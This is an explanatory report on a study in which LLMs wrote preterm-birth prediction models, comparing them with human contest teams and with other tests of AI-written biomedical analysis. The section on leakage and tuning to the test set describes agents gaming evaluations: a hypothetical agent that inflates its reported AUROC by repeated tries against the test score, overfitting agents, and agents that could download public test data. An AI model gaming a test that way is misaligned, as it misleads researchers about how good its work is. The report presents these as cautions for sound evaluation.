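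If the top team's true lead is 0.11, a test with 148 women would find it statistically significant only about 40% of the time. Raising that to 80%, the usual target in study planning, would take about 380 women.

The early preterm result is significant despite having only 13 cases because the gap is so wide. Its p-value of 0.008 would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for four comparisons. But the size of the gap is very uncertain, and by the same calculation the top team's lead could be anywhere from about 0.09 to 0.57.

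### 0.87 or 0.92?

Golob and colleagues give the winning score on the early preterm task as 0.87, while Sarwal and colleagues give the top team's score as 0.92. The later paper doesn't explain the change.

One difference is that the contest ranked teams by their average AUROC over 1,000 bootstrap samples of the test set, not by a single AUROC. This probably doesn't explain a rise of 0.05, because averaging over bootstrap samples normally changes an AUROC very little. The winning preterm score changed only from 0.69 to 0.68 between the papers.

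Sarwal and colleagues may have used a slightly different set of women or samples. The contest paper is inconsistent about the number of test women, giving 148 in its results and 152 in part of its methods. Sarwal and colleagues may also have picked a different entry as the best. The organisers' combined model scored 0.91, close to the new figure, but it wasn't a team's entry.

With only 13 cases, moving a single woman two-thirds of the way up the ranking would raise 0.87 to 0.92.

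The top team is far ahead with either figure, but the strength of the statistical evidence depends on which is right. If the lead were 0.28 instead of 0.33, with the same margin of error, the p-value would be about 0.02, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05 but above the corrected one.

### What the LLMs' programs did not have

Sarwal and colleagues simplified both tasks for the LLMs, giving them one sample per woman and one kind of measurement, the relative abundance of each type of bacteria. The LLMs had no repeated samples, diversity measures, community types or demographic information. The researchers acknowledge that this may have put the LLMs at a disadvantage. It is unclear how much of the gap this explains, and the evidence from the contest is mixed.

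The winning early preterm model is the best reason to think the LLMs' programs did worse because of their data. It was a random forest with default settings, which is about the first thing a programmer would try and which an LLM could easily write, so the code can't explain that team's large lead. The model's most important measurements included diversity, race, community type and the week of sampling, none of which the LLMs' programs had.

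The best reason for doubt is that the median team had access to all the extra data and scored no better than the best AI-written models, so the data alone did not produce a good score. The comparison is also mildly favorable to the LLMs, which did as well as the median team with less information and a single attempt.

In the contest, a team called USF biostat achieved an AUROC above 0.80 on the early preterm task using only one table of bacterial measurements, which recorded phylotypes at medium detail. Golob and colleagues identified this by shuffling each table in turn to see which ones the model relied on. A single table can therefore contain a lot of the signal. But the team could still draw on several samples per woman, and the shuffling didn't test its use of age, race or sampling week.

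The week of sampling explains only a small part of the gap. When the organisers removed it, the scores of the top two early preterm models fell by 0.02 to 0.03. On the preterm task, the runner-up's score fell from 0.64 to 0.60 and the winner's score didn't change.

It's harder to judge whether repeated samples improve predictions, and Golob and colleagues leave that question to future research. Averaging several samples should smooth out temporary changes in a woman's bacteria, and a later sample may be more informative because it's closer to the birth.

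Researchers could separate the effect of the data from that of the code by running the winning teams' programs on the simplified table, or by giving the LLMs the full set of tables. Sarwal and colleagues report neither experiment. Until someone runs one, the gap of 0.33 on the early preterm task can't measure how much better people are at writing the code, because the team also had richer data than the LLM.

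### How much vaginal bacteria can reveal

A low score matters less if nobody could have scored much higher, which seems to be roughly the case for preterm birth as a whole.

Huang and colleagues fitted random forests to 12 datasets covering 2,039 women, of whom 586 delivered preterm. When they trained and tested a model within the same dataset, the AUROC ranged from 0.32 to 0.68. A score well below 0.5 is usually an artifact of a small dataset. When they trained on one dataset and tested on another, only 22% of the pairs exceeded 0.6, and 3% exceeded 0.7. By this standard, an AUROC of 0.57 for an AI-written model tested on women from two new hospitals is normal. Several of the 12 datasets were also in the contest's training data, so the two studies are not fully independent.

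Models transfer poorly partly because they rely on patterns specific to the dataset they were trained on. *Aerococcus* was the most important bacterium in one dataset from Detroit but was unimportant in the other 11. When Huang and colleagues removed it from the Detroit model, the model's predictions improved for most of the other datasets.

In 10 of the 12 datasets, *Lactobacillus crispatus* was less abundant in women who delivered preterm, and in 11, *Gardnerella* was more abundant. But even a real difference between group averages can be of little use for predicting one woman's outcome, because the groups overlap so much.

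Early preterm birth is easier to predict than late preterm birth. Huang and colleagues repeated the analysis in the seven datasets with enough cases, using equal numbers of early and late preterm births. They compared these only with births at 39 weeks or later, which makes the task somewhat easier than the one in the contest. For births between 34 and 37 weeks, no combination of training and test data scored above 0.65. For births before 32 weeks, 21 combinations scored at least 0.65, and seven of those exceeded 0.75.

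A plausible biological reason is that infection spreading from the vagina to the womb causes a larger share of very early births than of later ones. The late group includes many women who delivered just short of 37 weeks and may differ little from those who delivered just after. So there was probably a signal to find on the early preterm task, and the best AI-written model, at 0.59, either missed most of it or lacked the data to detect it. The top team's 0.87 or 0.92 is still unusually high compared with other studies, and with 13 cases it could easily be an overestimate.

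#### Newer studies

Some later papers report higher scores for preterm birth as a whole, but most did not test their models on women from somewhere new. In *The vaginal microbial signatures of preterm birth woman*, the model's AUROC fell from 0.88 on the pooled data from 337 women to an average of 0.63 when the researchers left out one study at a time and predicted its outcomes from the others.

McKee, Bassis and colleagues (2025), in *Vaginal microbiome structure in pregnancy and host factors predict preterm birth*, analysed 677 women from several US cohorts, 12% of whom delivered preterm. They trained models on 80% of the data and tested them on the rest. The AUROC was 0.70 with all bacteria, 0.64 with all bacteria plus facts about the mother, and 0.77 with the 20 most predictive bacteria plus facts about the mother. The test data would contain only about 16 preterm births, so the AUROC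 of random scores would have a standard deviation of nearly 0.08. The differences of 0.06 and 0.07 from the model using all bacteria alone may well be chance.

The split also leaves women from the same cohorts on both sides. All the women in the Atlanta cohort were Black, and Black women had 84% of all the preterm births. A model that only identified samples from Atlanta might therefore predict preterm birth better than chance. The odds of preterm birth were about four times higher in women with a diverse mix of bacteria than in women with mostly *L. crispatus*, after adjustment for race, age, education and earlier births. But when the cohorts were analysed separately, the association was clear only in Atlanta.

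In a smaller study, *Leakage-aware machine learning reveals structured clinical and vaginal microbiome patterns*, Ruhle, Espinosa-Maldonado and colleagues (2026) followed 43 women in Mexico City, 14 of whom delivered preterm. Their best model combined bacterial and clinical data and had an average AUROC of 0.81. They kept all of a woman's samples together when splitting the data and chose which measurements to use separately for each split, which avoids the most common ways of inflating a score. But each test group contained only two or three preterm births, and the researchers say 0.81 describes these 43 women and does not estimate how well the model would predict elsewhere.

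The clinical information also makes the score of 0.81 hard to compare with results from bacteria alone. The candidate variables for the model included whether the waters broke before term, which is close to being the outcome itself. This variable may not have driven the score, since body mass index and weight before pregnancy were among the most consistently important measurements.

In *Interpretable deep neural network identifies robust biomarkers for diseases*, Hu, Ma and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the contest data with a new method for choosing measurements, and called the task "particularly challenging". Their method picked more than 200 measurements, compared with fewer than 20 for older methods, and predicted more accurately. This suggests that the signal consists of many weak associations rather than a few strong ones. Such a signal is hard for either people or AI systems to extract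 from data on 1,268 women.

#### Accuracy and usefulness

UCSF's *Predicting Early Deliveries*, a news item about the contest, reports that the best models had "up to 87% accuracy" for early preterm birth and 69% for preterm birth. These figures are AUROCs, not shares of correct predictions. A model that predicted "not early preterm" for every woman in the test set would be right 91% of the time but useless. The winning early preterm model made the same predictions in the version without the week of sampling. It missed all 13 women who delivered early preterm because none of their risk scores reached the default cut-off, yet its AUROC was 0.84. A hospital would have to set a lower cut-off before using it.

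KBJ's model, an example of what a usable cut-off might achieve, identified 10 of the 13 early preterm births (before 32 weeks) and wrongly flagged about 28 of the other 135 women. At the same rates in the general population, where about 1.5% of births are this early, only about one in 19 flagged women would deliver before 32 weeks.

That could still help researchers choose participants for a trial of a preventive treatment, since their risk would be more than three times the average. Golob and colleagues consider the models "shovel ready" for clinical trials, and Marina Sirota told UCSF that the team hopes to test the combined model in one. A trial that enrolled women before their outcomes were known would also provide the larger and more representative test set that both preterm birth tasks lacked.

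## Time taken: seconds, months and years

In the UCSF news account, Gadye contrasts code written in minutes with computer science teams that spent months on the data. The minutes are the time an LLM took to write one program, while the months are the time teams had in a contest. The gap is much smaller when the same stages are compared.

| Stage | AI study | People |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a program | A few seconds to 2 minutes | A few hours to a few days (UCSF's estimate) |
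| Running it on the placenta data | A few hours | Dozens of hours (top three teams) |
| Start to results | About 3 months | About 2.5 months (microbiome contest, launch to close) |
| Results to publication | About 10 months | 15 months (microbiome contest) |

### Writing and running the code

Sarwal and colleagues report that the successful LLMs typically took between a few seconds and 2 minutes to produce a program. Gadye estimates that experienced programmers would take a few hours to a few days, though the study didn't time anyone writing the same code by hand. The estimate would have to be very wrong for the LLMs not to have been faster. If "a few" means three, they were at least 90 times faster (2 minutes against three hours) and perhaps thousands of times faster (10 seconds against three working days).

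The 2 minutes don't include writing the prompt or fixing code that fails. Nine of the 24 programs from the four successful systems didn't work. If each had taken half an hour to fix, the repairs would have added about 11 minutes per program, averaged over all 24. That would still be much quicker than writing the code from scratch.

An LLM saves the most time when someone wants many programs. Those four systems wrote 24, and o3-mini-high wrote another 18 in its repeat runs. At 2 minutes each, all 42 would take less than an hour and a half. A programmer would need about 16 working days at three hours per program, or six months at three days per program. An analyst with an LLM can therefore try methods that would not be worth coding by hand.

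On the placenta task, the LLMs' programs took a few hours to run, so a researcher would have had the code within minutes but no predictions until later that day. The top three teams needed dozens of hours to fit their models. This difference probably has more to do with the choice of method than with who wrote the code. A single ridge regression is quick to fit, whoever writes the code, while the winning team's model had three stages. Sarwal and colleagues also don't say whether the teams' computers were comparable to their own server.

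Slow models can also be hard to analyze after a contest. When Golob and colleagues examined which measurements the best microbiome models relied on, they excluded any model that took 10 seconds or more to make a prediction.

### The three-month deadline

The microbiome contest was open for 73 days, a little less than the three months that Gadye and Sarwal and colleagues mention. The placenta contest probably lasted no more than four months, because DREAM Challenges lists it under June 3, 2024, and the conference programme on ISCB's website lists a session on it for October 1.

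These are deadlines, and nobody recorded how many hours the teams worked. Some teams had less time than the contest allowed because they joined late. The blood contest opened on May 4, 2019 and had attracted more than 150 participants by early July, according to Wayne State University (2019). The university later announced a final number of over 500. Some latecomers may have joined only for the contest's second part, on preterm birth, but anyone who joined the blood task in July had weeks rather than months to work on it.

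A good entry didn't always need much time. The winning early preterm model was a random forest with default settings, which an experienced programmer could write in an afternoon once the tables were ready. The organisers had given every team a working random forest as an example. If an LLM were compared with the first model a competent person could submit, the human time would probably be hours or days.

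The teams also had to complete tasks that the LLMs did not. In the microbiome contest, they had to accept a data use agreement and package their model in a Docker container, which bundles a program with all the software it needs, so that the organisers could run it on the hidden data. Teams that wanted credit as part of the contest's research community also had to publish their code, describe their method and fill in a survey.

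### From the first idea to a published paper

Live Science reports that the AI project took about three months to produce results and six to reach submission. The contest teams' part ended at the deadline, and the organisers then spent a long time analysing the entries and writing them up. Live Science is therefore wrong to say that "the same process" took the teams years.

The AI project took three months to produce results, which is no faster than the microbiome contest, which ran for ten and a half weeks from launch to close. However, the AI project covered the data from all three contests, and its three months include planning, which the contest's ten and a half weeks do not. The LLMs spent an hour and a half writing, well under 1% of the working time in those three months, so speeding up that step would not have brought the results forward noticeably.

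The same arithmetic applies to an ordinary research project. Suppose a project takes 130 working days, or about six months, and nine of those days are spent writing three programs. An LLM that wrote the programs instantly would shorten the project by 7%.

Gadye writes that compiling and publishing the results of the microbiome contest took nearly two years. The paper came out on December 21, 2023, 15 months after the contest closed on September 16, 2022, and 17 months after it launched. "Nearly two years" therefore either includes some of the preparation or is imprecise.

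The nearly two years up to publication are also not directly comparable with the six months up to submission. The preprint by Sarwal and colleagues dates from July 7, 2025, and the journal published the paper on February 17, 2026. If the team submitted the paper at about the same time as the preprint, the project began around January 2025, when OpenAI released o3-mini.

| Project | Start | Publication | Months |
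|---|---|---|---|
| Blood contest | May 2019 (launch) | June 2021 | 25 |
| Microbiome contest | July 2022 (launch) | December 2023 | 17 |
| Placenta contest | June 2024 (launch) | August 2025 | 14 |
| AI study | About January 2025 (first idea) | February 2026 | About 13 |

By this measure, the AI study was only about a month quicker than the placenta contest. Getting from preprint to publication took seven months, longer than the project had taken up to submission, even though Marina Sirota told Live Science that the team "got lucky with the review process".

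The table slightly favours the contests, because it counts their time from launch, when the organisers had already done months or years of work. But the contest papers also report more scientific work. Golob and colleagues checked that the entries were reproducible, worked out which bacteria the best models relied on, and tested combinations of models. Tarca and colleagues reported a second contest on preterm birth and compared RNA with proteins in the blood. Sarwal and colleagues compared scores and completion rates, which take less time to analyse and write up.

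### What the contests had already done

ISCB's notice for the microbiome contest divides a DREAM challenge into five stages: pose, prepare, engage, evaluate and share. The LLMs took over most of the "engage" stage, in which organisers recruit teams to build models. The questions, the data and the human scores were ready before the AI project began.

Preparing the data had been the slowest part. For the three contests, laboratories made new measurements on about 1,400 samples: 703 of blood, 331 of vaginal fluid and 384 of placenta. The blood came from women who gave samples roughly every four weeks until delivery, so collecting a full set from one woman could take more than six months, and AI cannot speed that up.

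The public data also took work to gather. Golob and colleagues downloaded the nine microbiome training studies between May 2016 and January 2022. They can't have worked on them continuously throughout that period, and some of the early downloads may have been for other research. But they had to ask other researchers for missing clinical details, and two of the nine datasets are available only to researchers who apply for access.

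The contests also provided human results to compare with the LLMs' results. An RMSE of 1.12 weeks is hard to interpret without knowing that the best human team achieved 1.24. A researcher with a new question has no such ranking and would have to find another way to judge whether the LLM's model is any good.

The preprint's abstract said that LLMs could increase research output in analyses of "standardized datasets from public repositories". The published abstract omits that qualification. The preprint's wording fits the experiment better, because the experiment tested only standardised public data.

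Sirota thinks generative AI can also speed up data cleaning and normalisation (putting measurements from different batches or laboratories on a common scale). That is plausible for tasks that consist of writing code, such as converting files, renaming columns or running a standard correction. Generative AI would do little to shorten the wait for another research group's records or for permission to use a restricted dataset.

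The study provides little evidence about data preparation. The blood task came closest to testing this, and only three of the eight systems completed it. Mistakes in data cleaning can also be hard to spot, because a program that normalises data badly may still run to the end.

Sirota's team also hopes to spend less time reading the literature. It has built Chat PTB, a chatbot that uses papers by the March of Dimes research network to answer questions, and gives references. According to Live Science, this cuts search time from hours to seconds. As with the code, somebody still has to check the answers, and the comparison should include that time.

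### Could junior researchers do this alone?

Gadye writes that "even a junior research duo", a master's student and a high school student, built viable prediction models with AI. Sirota told Live Science that their effectiveness "truly inspired and amazed" her. The study supports the more modest claim that a person who can run a program, given clean data and a good prompt, can get a model about as accurate as the median team's without writing the code.

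Writing a good prompt still takes expertise. Gadye describes the prompts as "short but highly specialized", and more experienced colleagues had designed the test. A beginner working alone might have put blood samples from the same woman in both the training set and the test set, or kept the late samples that reveal the answer on the early preterm task. The contest organisers had removed both problems before the students started.

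Experts were also involved at the end, when they reviewed the output of every program. Gadye notes that scientists still have to watch for misleading results and step in when the AI fails. A student who can't read code could ask the LLM to fix a crash, but would be unlikely to notice a program that runs and gives the wrong answer.

In Gadye's account, Adi Tarca predicts that people with little training in data science will sometimes manage without "wide collaborations". This project was a fairly wide collaboration, with 12 authors from several institutions, seven of whom share the credit for the first draft. The students may well have done most of the prompting and running, but the paper can't show how far they would have got without the other ten authors.

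The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how long the same students would have taken without an LLM, or how much faster an experienced analyst would have been with one. A proper test would give beginners a research question and unprepared data, let a randomly chosen half of them use an LLM, and record the time taken, the accuracy of the models and the number of unnoticed mistakes. In their discussion, Sarwal and colleagues claim more narrowly that LLMs let people without coding skills prototype an analysis, though a prototype still needs somebody who can tell whether it works.

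## What other tests of AI-written biomedical analysis show

Sarwal and colleagues gave each LLM one attempt at a well-defined prediction problem with tidy data. Other researchers have given LLMs more complex analyses, or let them run their code and revise it for hours. In these tests, LLMs did worst when an analysis had to be exactly right, and improved when they had a plan or a chance to revise. Agents from around the end of 2025 almost always produced a working contest entry, but they could overestimate how good it was.

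### Reproducing published analyses

*Can Large Language Models Replace Data Scientists in Biomedical Research?* (Wang, Danek and colleagues, 2024) turned 39 published studies into 293 coding tasks, 128 in Python and 165 in R. All the studies use patient data from cBioPortal, a public database of cancer genetics. Each task is one step of a study's analysis, such as merging patient records with mutation data or plotting survival in two groups. The LLM receives a short question, a description of the tables, and any code from earlier steps. The LLM's program passes only if its output satisfies every check the researchers wrote for the task.

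Most of the six LLMs tested passed 40–80% of the easy Python tasks on the first attempt, 15–40% of the medium tasks and 5–15% of the hard ones. There is no human score to compare these with, because the researchers' own solutions define the right answer.

GPT-4o was tested in both studies. It completed five of eight combinations of task and language in the preterm birth study, but passed only about 35% of these Python tasks without a plan to follow. One reason for the difference is that an analysis step usually has a single right answer. A program that keeps the wrong patients fails even if it runs without an error, as most of the failed programs did. On a prediction task, by contrast, many different models can score reasonably well, and Sarwal and colleagues counted any program that ran to the end as a success.

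The data were also more complicated. Each study had several linked tables, some with thousands of columns, so the LLM had to work out which tables to combine. But the prompt listed column names and typical values, which made the tasks easier than the blood task in that respect.

#### The effect of a plan

GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 35.3% to 56.6% when people wrote a step-by-step plan for it. In a separate experiment, LLMs corrected their own code using feedback on what had gone wrong, which raised accuracy from 34.3% to 45.5%. The second gain is partly artificial because the feedback included results from the same checks that decided whether the program passed, and a researcher with a new question has no such checks.

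*Nature Biomedical Engineering* published the final version of the study in January 2026. According to Live Science, the LLMs' accuracy was below 40% when they worked out the analysis alone, and reached 74% when they drafted a plan that a researcher reviewed before any coding began.

Most of that jump may come from planning and error correction rather than from the reviewer. BioDSA's *DSWizard*, the research team's page about its agent, describes a system that inspects the data, writes a plan, turns the plan into code, runs it and fixes the errors. It passed 90% of 30 easy tasks and 76% of 38 medium ones. For the 60 hard tasks, the page gives 48% in one place and 55% in another, which puts the overall rate at 66–69%. The page mentions no human reviewer. If nobody reviewed those plans, the reviewer accounts for only the last few points of the improvement. Review has other benefits, though.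 Zifeng Wang told Live Science that the aim is to make the intermediate steps visible enough for researchers to check them.

LLMs did fairly well in the preterm birth study partly because its prompts already specified the outcome, the training and test sets, and the metric, which would otherwise need to be decided in a plan. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, a 2026 review, reports that the accuracy of LLM-written statistical code ranged from 32% to 93%, depending on how specific the prompt was and how complex the task was.

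Much newer systems still struggle when nobody has made those decisions for them. *DrugTargetWorld* (2026) gives agents a biobank with genetic data, protein measurements and health records for 54,000 simulated people. The agents have to decide how to measure a disease, find the proteins that cause it, and say whether a drug should raise or lower each one. The simulation's designers know the true causes, so they can grade the answers. The best two of the nine agents, Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 40 and 35 out of 100.

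On *BioStudyBench*, by contrast, the best agents reproduced about 95% of published findings. The two results are compatible because *BioStudyBench* gives agents the question that a study answered, while *DrugTargetWorld* also tests whether they can tell a cause from an association and judge when they have enough evidence. The leading agents could do most of the individual analyses in *DrugTargetWorld* but could not reliably combine them into a conclusion.

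#### Code that is nearly right

Wang and colleagues also looked at how useful imperfect code can be. Five medical researchers worked on some of the tasks with an LLM, and could ask it for new code or corrections until their programs passed. About 80% of the code they submitted came from the LLM. No group worked without an LLM, so this doesn't show how much time they saved, but it suggests that a failed program is often a usable draft.

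### Competing on public leaderboards

The experiment most like the preterm birth study took place in a classroom at Duke University. Ma and Ji (2025), in *Evaluating large language models in biomedical data science challenges*, had 33 graduate students use OpenAI's o1 or o3 on six contests from Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests. The students could write to the LLM only in plain language, with no code of their own. The contests used simple tables of data, some on medical subjects such as obesity, smoking and liver disease, and others on poisonous mushrooms and abalone.

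The students' final code produced valid predictions in 95% of cases. In the preterm birth study, only 15 of the 24 programs from the online systems did. The students had easier data, and those who used o3 had a newer model. But all of the students could also paste an error message back and ask for a correction, which was their most common strategy and one that Sarwal and colleagues ruled out.

Most of the students' entries beat between 25% and 75% of the human entrants. R and Python did about equally well. These tables didn't require packages for biological data, so this result fits the explanation that R's advantage in the preterm birth study came largely from those packages.

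Ma and Ji then tried o3 on six harder contests, which involved medical images, brain recordings and molecules. It beat only about 20% of the human entrants. These entrants were probably stronger than those in the simple contests, because only the harder ones offered prize money.

DrivenData, which runs data science contests, has tested AI agents on three of its own. *AI Agents in Data Science Competitions* (Clark) describes how Anthropic's Claude Code (with Opus 4.5) and OpenAI's Codex (with GPT-5.2) performed with 24 hours per contest and no expert guidance. In the only contest about health, entrants used a table of survey data to predict who had received flu vaccines. The others involved photographs of wild animals and recordings of children's reading exercises.

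BioML-Bench is a more specifically biomedical set of 24 problems, covering medical imaging, drug discovery, protein engineering and gene activity in single cells. In *AutoScientists*, Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) tested a team of nine Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents on it. Three agents proposed experiments and six ran them, and the agents criticised each other's proposals before using computing time on them. The team completed all 24 tasks.

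| Test | Problems | AI system | Human entrants beaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Ji | Six simple tables | o1 or o3, prompted by students | Mostly 25–75% |
| Ma and Ji | Six complex contests | o3, standard prompts | About 20% |
| Clark | Flu vaccination table | Claude Code / Codex | 89% / 87% |
| Clark | Children's recordings | Claude Code / Codex | 13% / 51% |
| Gao and colleagues | 24 biomedical problems | Nine Claude agents | 74% on average |

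By this measure, the best AI-written models in the preterm birth study beat about half of the teams on three tasks and all of them on the placenta task. The ranges overlap, but the competitors differ so much between tests that the percentages are weak evidence of which AI system is better.

Ranks can also be far apart when scores are close. On the flu vaccination table, Claude Code came 251st out of 2,277, but its score was 93% of the way from DrivenData's simple example solution to the winning entry. Clark suggests that scores in a contest like this may be close to the limit of what is possible with the data, so all competent entrants score about the same. This may also be true of the preterm task to a lesser degree, with both the median team and the LLMs near the bottom of a narrow range of scores.

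The best kind of model differed between tests. In the Duke experiment, entries with gradient boosting (the type of model that won the preterm task) did significantly better, and entries with regression tended to do worse. On the placenta task, ridge regression beat everything else. This is probably because the data have different shapes. Kaggle's tables have relatively few columns, and the decision trees used in gradient boosting are good at finding thresholds and combinations among them. The placenta data have far more columns than rows, which suits ridge regression. An LLM that always used the most popular contest method would do well on Kaggle but could do badly on molecular data.

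### What revision adds to a single attempt

The first benefit of revision is that it gets broken programs to run. Clark writes that agents used to get stuck on an error until time or money ran out, but now reach a working submission "basically every time". An agent could probably have fixed many of the programs that failed in the preterm birth study.

A follow-up request can also improve programs that already work. Ma and Ji had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write a program for the six simple contests. They then told each model that the performance was not good enough and asked for a better answer. The second program beat the first in nearly 90% of cases and moved up the ranking by 11.5 percentage points on average. The LLMs had not seen a score or an error message, so the request alone was enough to produce the improvement. If Sarwal and colleagues had sent one such message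 per task, their AI-written models might well have done somewhat better.

Google has taken revision much further. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, describe a system called ERA that works in a loop:

1. An LLM writes a program for a task that has a numerical score.
2. ERA runs the program in an isolated environment and records its score.
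3. ERA chooses one of the programs written so far, favouring high scores but sometimes trying a less explored one.
4. The LLM rewrites that program, and the loop starts again from step 2.

The programs form a tree, so the search can go back to an earlier version when a line of revisions stops improving. On 16 Kaggle contests, the search did substantially better than a single attempt. It also beat the best of 1,000 separate attempts, so building on earlier programs helps more than just making many attempts.

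One of ERA's scientific tasks is directly relevant to the blood data. Researchers who combine gene activity measurements from several laboratories have to remove differences between batches without erasing real biology. ERA produced 87 methods for this, and 40 outscored every published method on a public leaderboard. The best scored 14% higher than the best published method. Much of its advantage came from applying an older batch correction called ComBat before comparing cells, a step that first appeared in attempt 429.

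Batch correction was also part of the winning human entry on the blood task. An agent that could measure the effect of each change would be more likely to find such a step than an LLM that never saw the data. However, Google's task made this easier by scoring batch removal directly.

ERA also forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions in the United States for the 2024–25 season. Its average error score was 26, compared with 29 for the combined forecast that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) coordinates from dozens of expert teams. The comparison somewhat favours ERA, which made its forecasts after the season using data as they stood on May 1, 2025. The expert teams forecast in real time, possibly from counts that hospitals later corrected.

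More elaborate arrangements of agents seem to improve results less than revision does. On BioML-Bench, a single agent that revised its own work beat 66% of human entrants on average, while the team of nine agents, with the same LLM and computing budget, beat 74%. The standard errors are 7 and 6 points across only 24 tasks, so the size of the team's lead is quite uncertain. The lead was largest in drug discovery and absent in protein engineering, where both beat 97% of entrants.

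Revision takes computing time, and fitting models took up most of the 24 hours in DrivenData's tests. The agents tended to choose short runs and often would not start one that lasted more than 15 minutes. The LLMs' programs took a few hours on the placenta data, so an agent might make only a handful of revisions in a day there unless it found a faster way to fit the model. More time does help. When Codex worked on the children's recordings for nine days instead of one, its best entry rose from 12th to 7th out of 37.

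### IVF and other clinical predictors

Two groups have used LLMs to build models that predict whether in vitro fertilisation (IVF) will lead to a pregnancy. *Large language models to facilitate pregnancy prediction after in vitro fertilization* (2024) compared an earlier published model with one that GPT-4 built and refined. GPT-4's model had an AUROC of 0.89, against 0.87 for the earlier model, and an accuracy of 79%, against 78%. Differences this small could not establish that GPT-4's model was better unless the test set was very large, but they do suggest that it was about as good.

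Fu, Liu and Bai (2025), in *Bridging clinical knowledge and machine learning*, gave ChatGPT-4o the records of 1,061 patients who had received a frozen embryo. The best model, a random forest, had an AUROC of 0.83 and an accuracy of 85%. If the researchers tested it on a fifth of the patients, about 212 people, the margin of error on that accuracy would be roughly 5 percentage points. They warn that the model may be overfitted because the training set was small and ChatGPT-4o had limited computing power. Sarwal and colleagues avoided the computing limit by running the LLMs' programs on their own server.

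These AUROCs are far above the 0.57 and 0.59 that the best AI-written models reached for preterm and early preterm birth, but that doesn't mean the code was better. The most important measurement in the model by Fu and colleagues was the level of beta-hCG, the hormone that pregnancy tests detect, a week after the embryo transfer. The model was therefore partly detecting pregnancies that had already begun. That might give patients an earlier answer, but it can't help a doctor decide whether to attempt the transfer.

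Results are more mixed for blood tests for other diseases. In *Benchmarking large language models for cell-free RNA diagnostic biomarker discovery*, Gaudio, Bliss and colleagues had LLMs build diagnostic models from fragments of RNA in blood. One LLM distinguished two childhood inflammatory diseases nearly as well as conventional methods did. Results were weaker for tuberculosis and chronic fatigue syndrome. The preterm birth study likewise found that an LLM's success on one molecular dataset was a poor predictor of its success on another.

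When there are very few patients, it may be better to ask an LLM for predictions directly than to ask it for code. Bigan and Dufour (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, gave GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.3 the records and outcomes of up to 50 patients and asked for a prediction about the next one. On average, the LLMs beat conventional models when there were fewer than 50 patients to learn from. LLMs already have some medical knowledge, which matters most when the data contain little information.

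That approach wouldn't suit the contest data, because a single placenta has 360,000 measurements and GPT-4o can take in only 128,000 tokens (the word fragments that LLMs process). There, 50 patients with 8 to 20 measurements each took up as many as 16,000 tokens.

### Leakage and tuning to the test set

Sarwal and colleagues found no leaks between the training and test sets in the successful programs. This is reassuring but covers only a narrow risk, because the prompts specified which samples belonged to which set. The finding also rests on just 15 programs. A program could still have misused the test set by fitting several models and reporting whichever did best on it, but none did. The LLMs never saw a test score, so they could not use one to improve their code.

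By contrast, an agent that runs its own code can fit the test set by luck with each revision if it sees the test score. The table below applies the calculation used for the human teams' repeated entries to a hypothetical agent that submits random risk scores and keeps the attempt with the highest AUROC.

| Attempts | Preterm task | Early preterm task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
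| 62 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

Codex produced 62 submissions for the children's recordings with hours to spare, so that row is realistic. An agent with no information could report an AUROC of 0.70 on the early preterm task, well above the 0.59 of the best AI-written model. Real revisions would inflate the score less, but nobody could tell from the reported score how much of it was luck.

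The usual safeguard is to let the agent tune its model on one dataset and score the final version on another. ERA used a separate dataset to develop its batch correction methods. Gao and colleagues kept the test answers outside the agents' workspace, though the protein engineering tasks had no hidden test set and relied on cross-validation.

A hidden test set doesn't prevent overfitting, but it does expose it. In Clark's tests, the agents often picked a final entry that was worse than one they had made earlier. Claude Code finished 51st of 573 on the wildlife photographs, although one of its earlier versions would have come 20th. On the children's recordings it finished 33rd of 37, below DrivenData's example solution, when an earlier version would have come 19th. It had planned to check its wildlife models by five-way cross-validation, then used a single split instead. Clark reports that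 agents overfit more in these tests than in earlier rounds. (The better ranks are themselves a little flattering, since Clark identified them from the leaderboard.)

Results on new data give a sense of how much tuning can inflate a score. Gao and colleagues' agents worked on a single experiment to improve an existing model of how mutations affect proteins. They raised the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings from 0.747 to 0.840, a gain of 0.093. The researchers then applied the method without further changes to all 217 experiments in the collection, where the average gain was 0.043, less than half as large. Part of the drop may reflect differences between experiments.

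Keeping training and test patients separate doesn't prevent every kind of data leak. A model that predicts pregnancy from a hormone measured after conception would pass any check on how the researchers split the patients. Someone also has to check whether a doctor would have each measurement by the time the prediction is needed.

### No rerun with newer models

Sarwal and colleagues call for tests of agents that refine their models, but nobody appears to have published a rerun of the four tasks with AI systems released since mid-2025. The failures of the 2025 systems therefore show only how those systems did in one attempt, not the limits of current ones.

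The other tests suggest that if agents repeated the study, nearly every program would probably run, including the Python programs for the blood task, because an agent can open a GEO record and find the label it needs. Accuracy could improve on the blood task, since the top human team was 0.9 weeks more accurate using the same measurements. The preterm task has less room for improvement, because even the top team reached only 0.68 with richer data. A rerun of the early preterm task should include the tables that the original left out.

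A fair rerun would be harder to arrange than the original because the test data for the bacterial and placenta tasks are now public. Newer LLMs may have seen the data in training, and an agent with internet access could download them. Bigan and Dufour avoided part of this problem by choosing datasets published after their LLMs' training data ended. A rerun of the pregnancy tasks could use samples from women who were in none of the three contests and keep the outcomes where the agent can't reach them.
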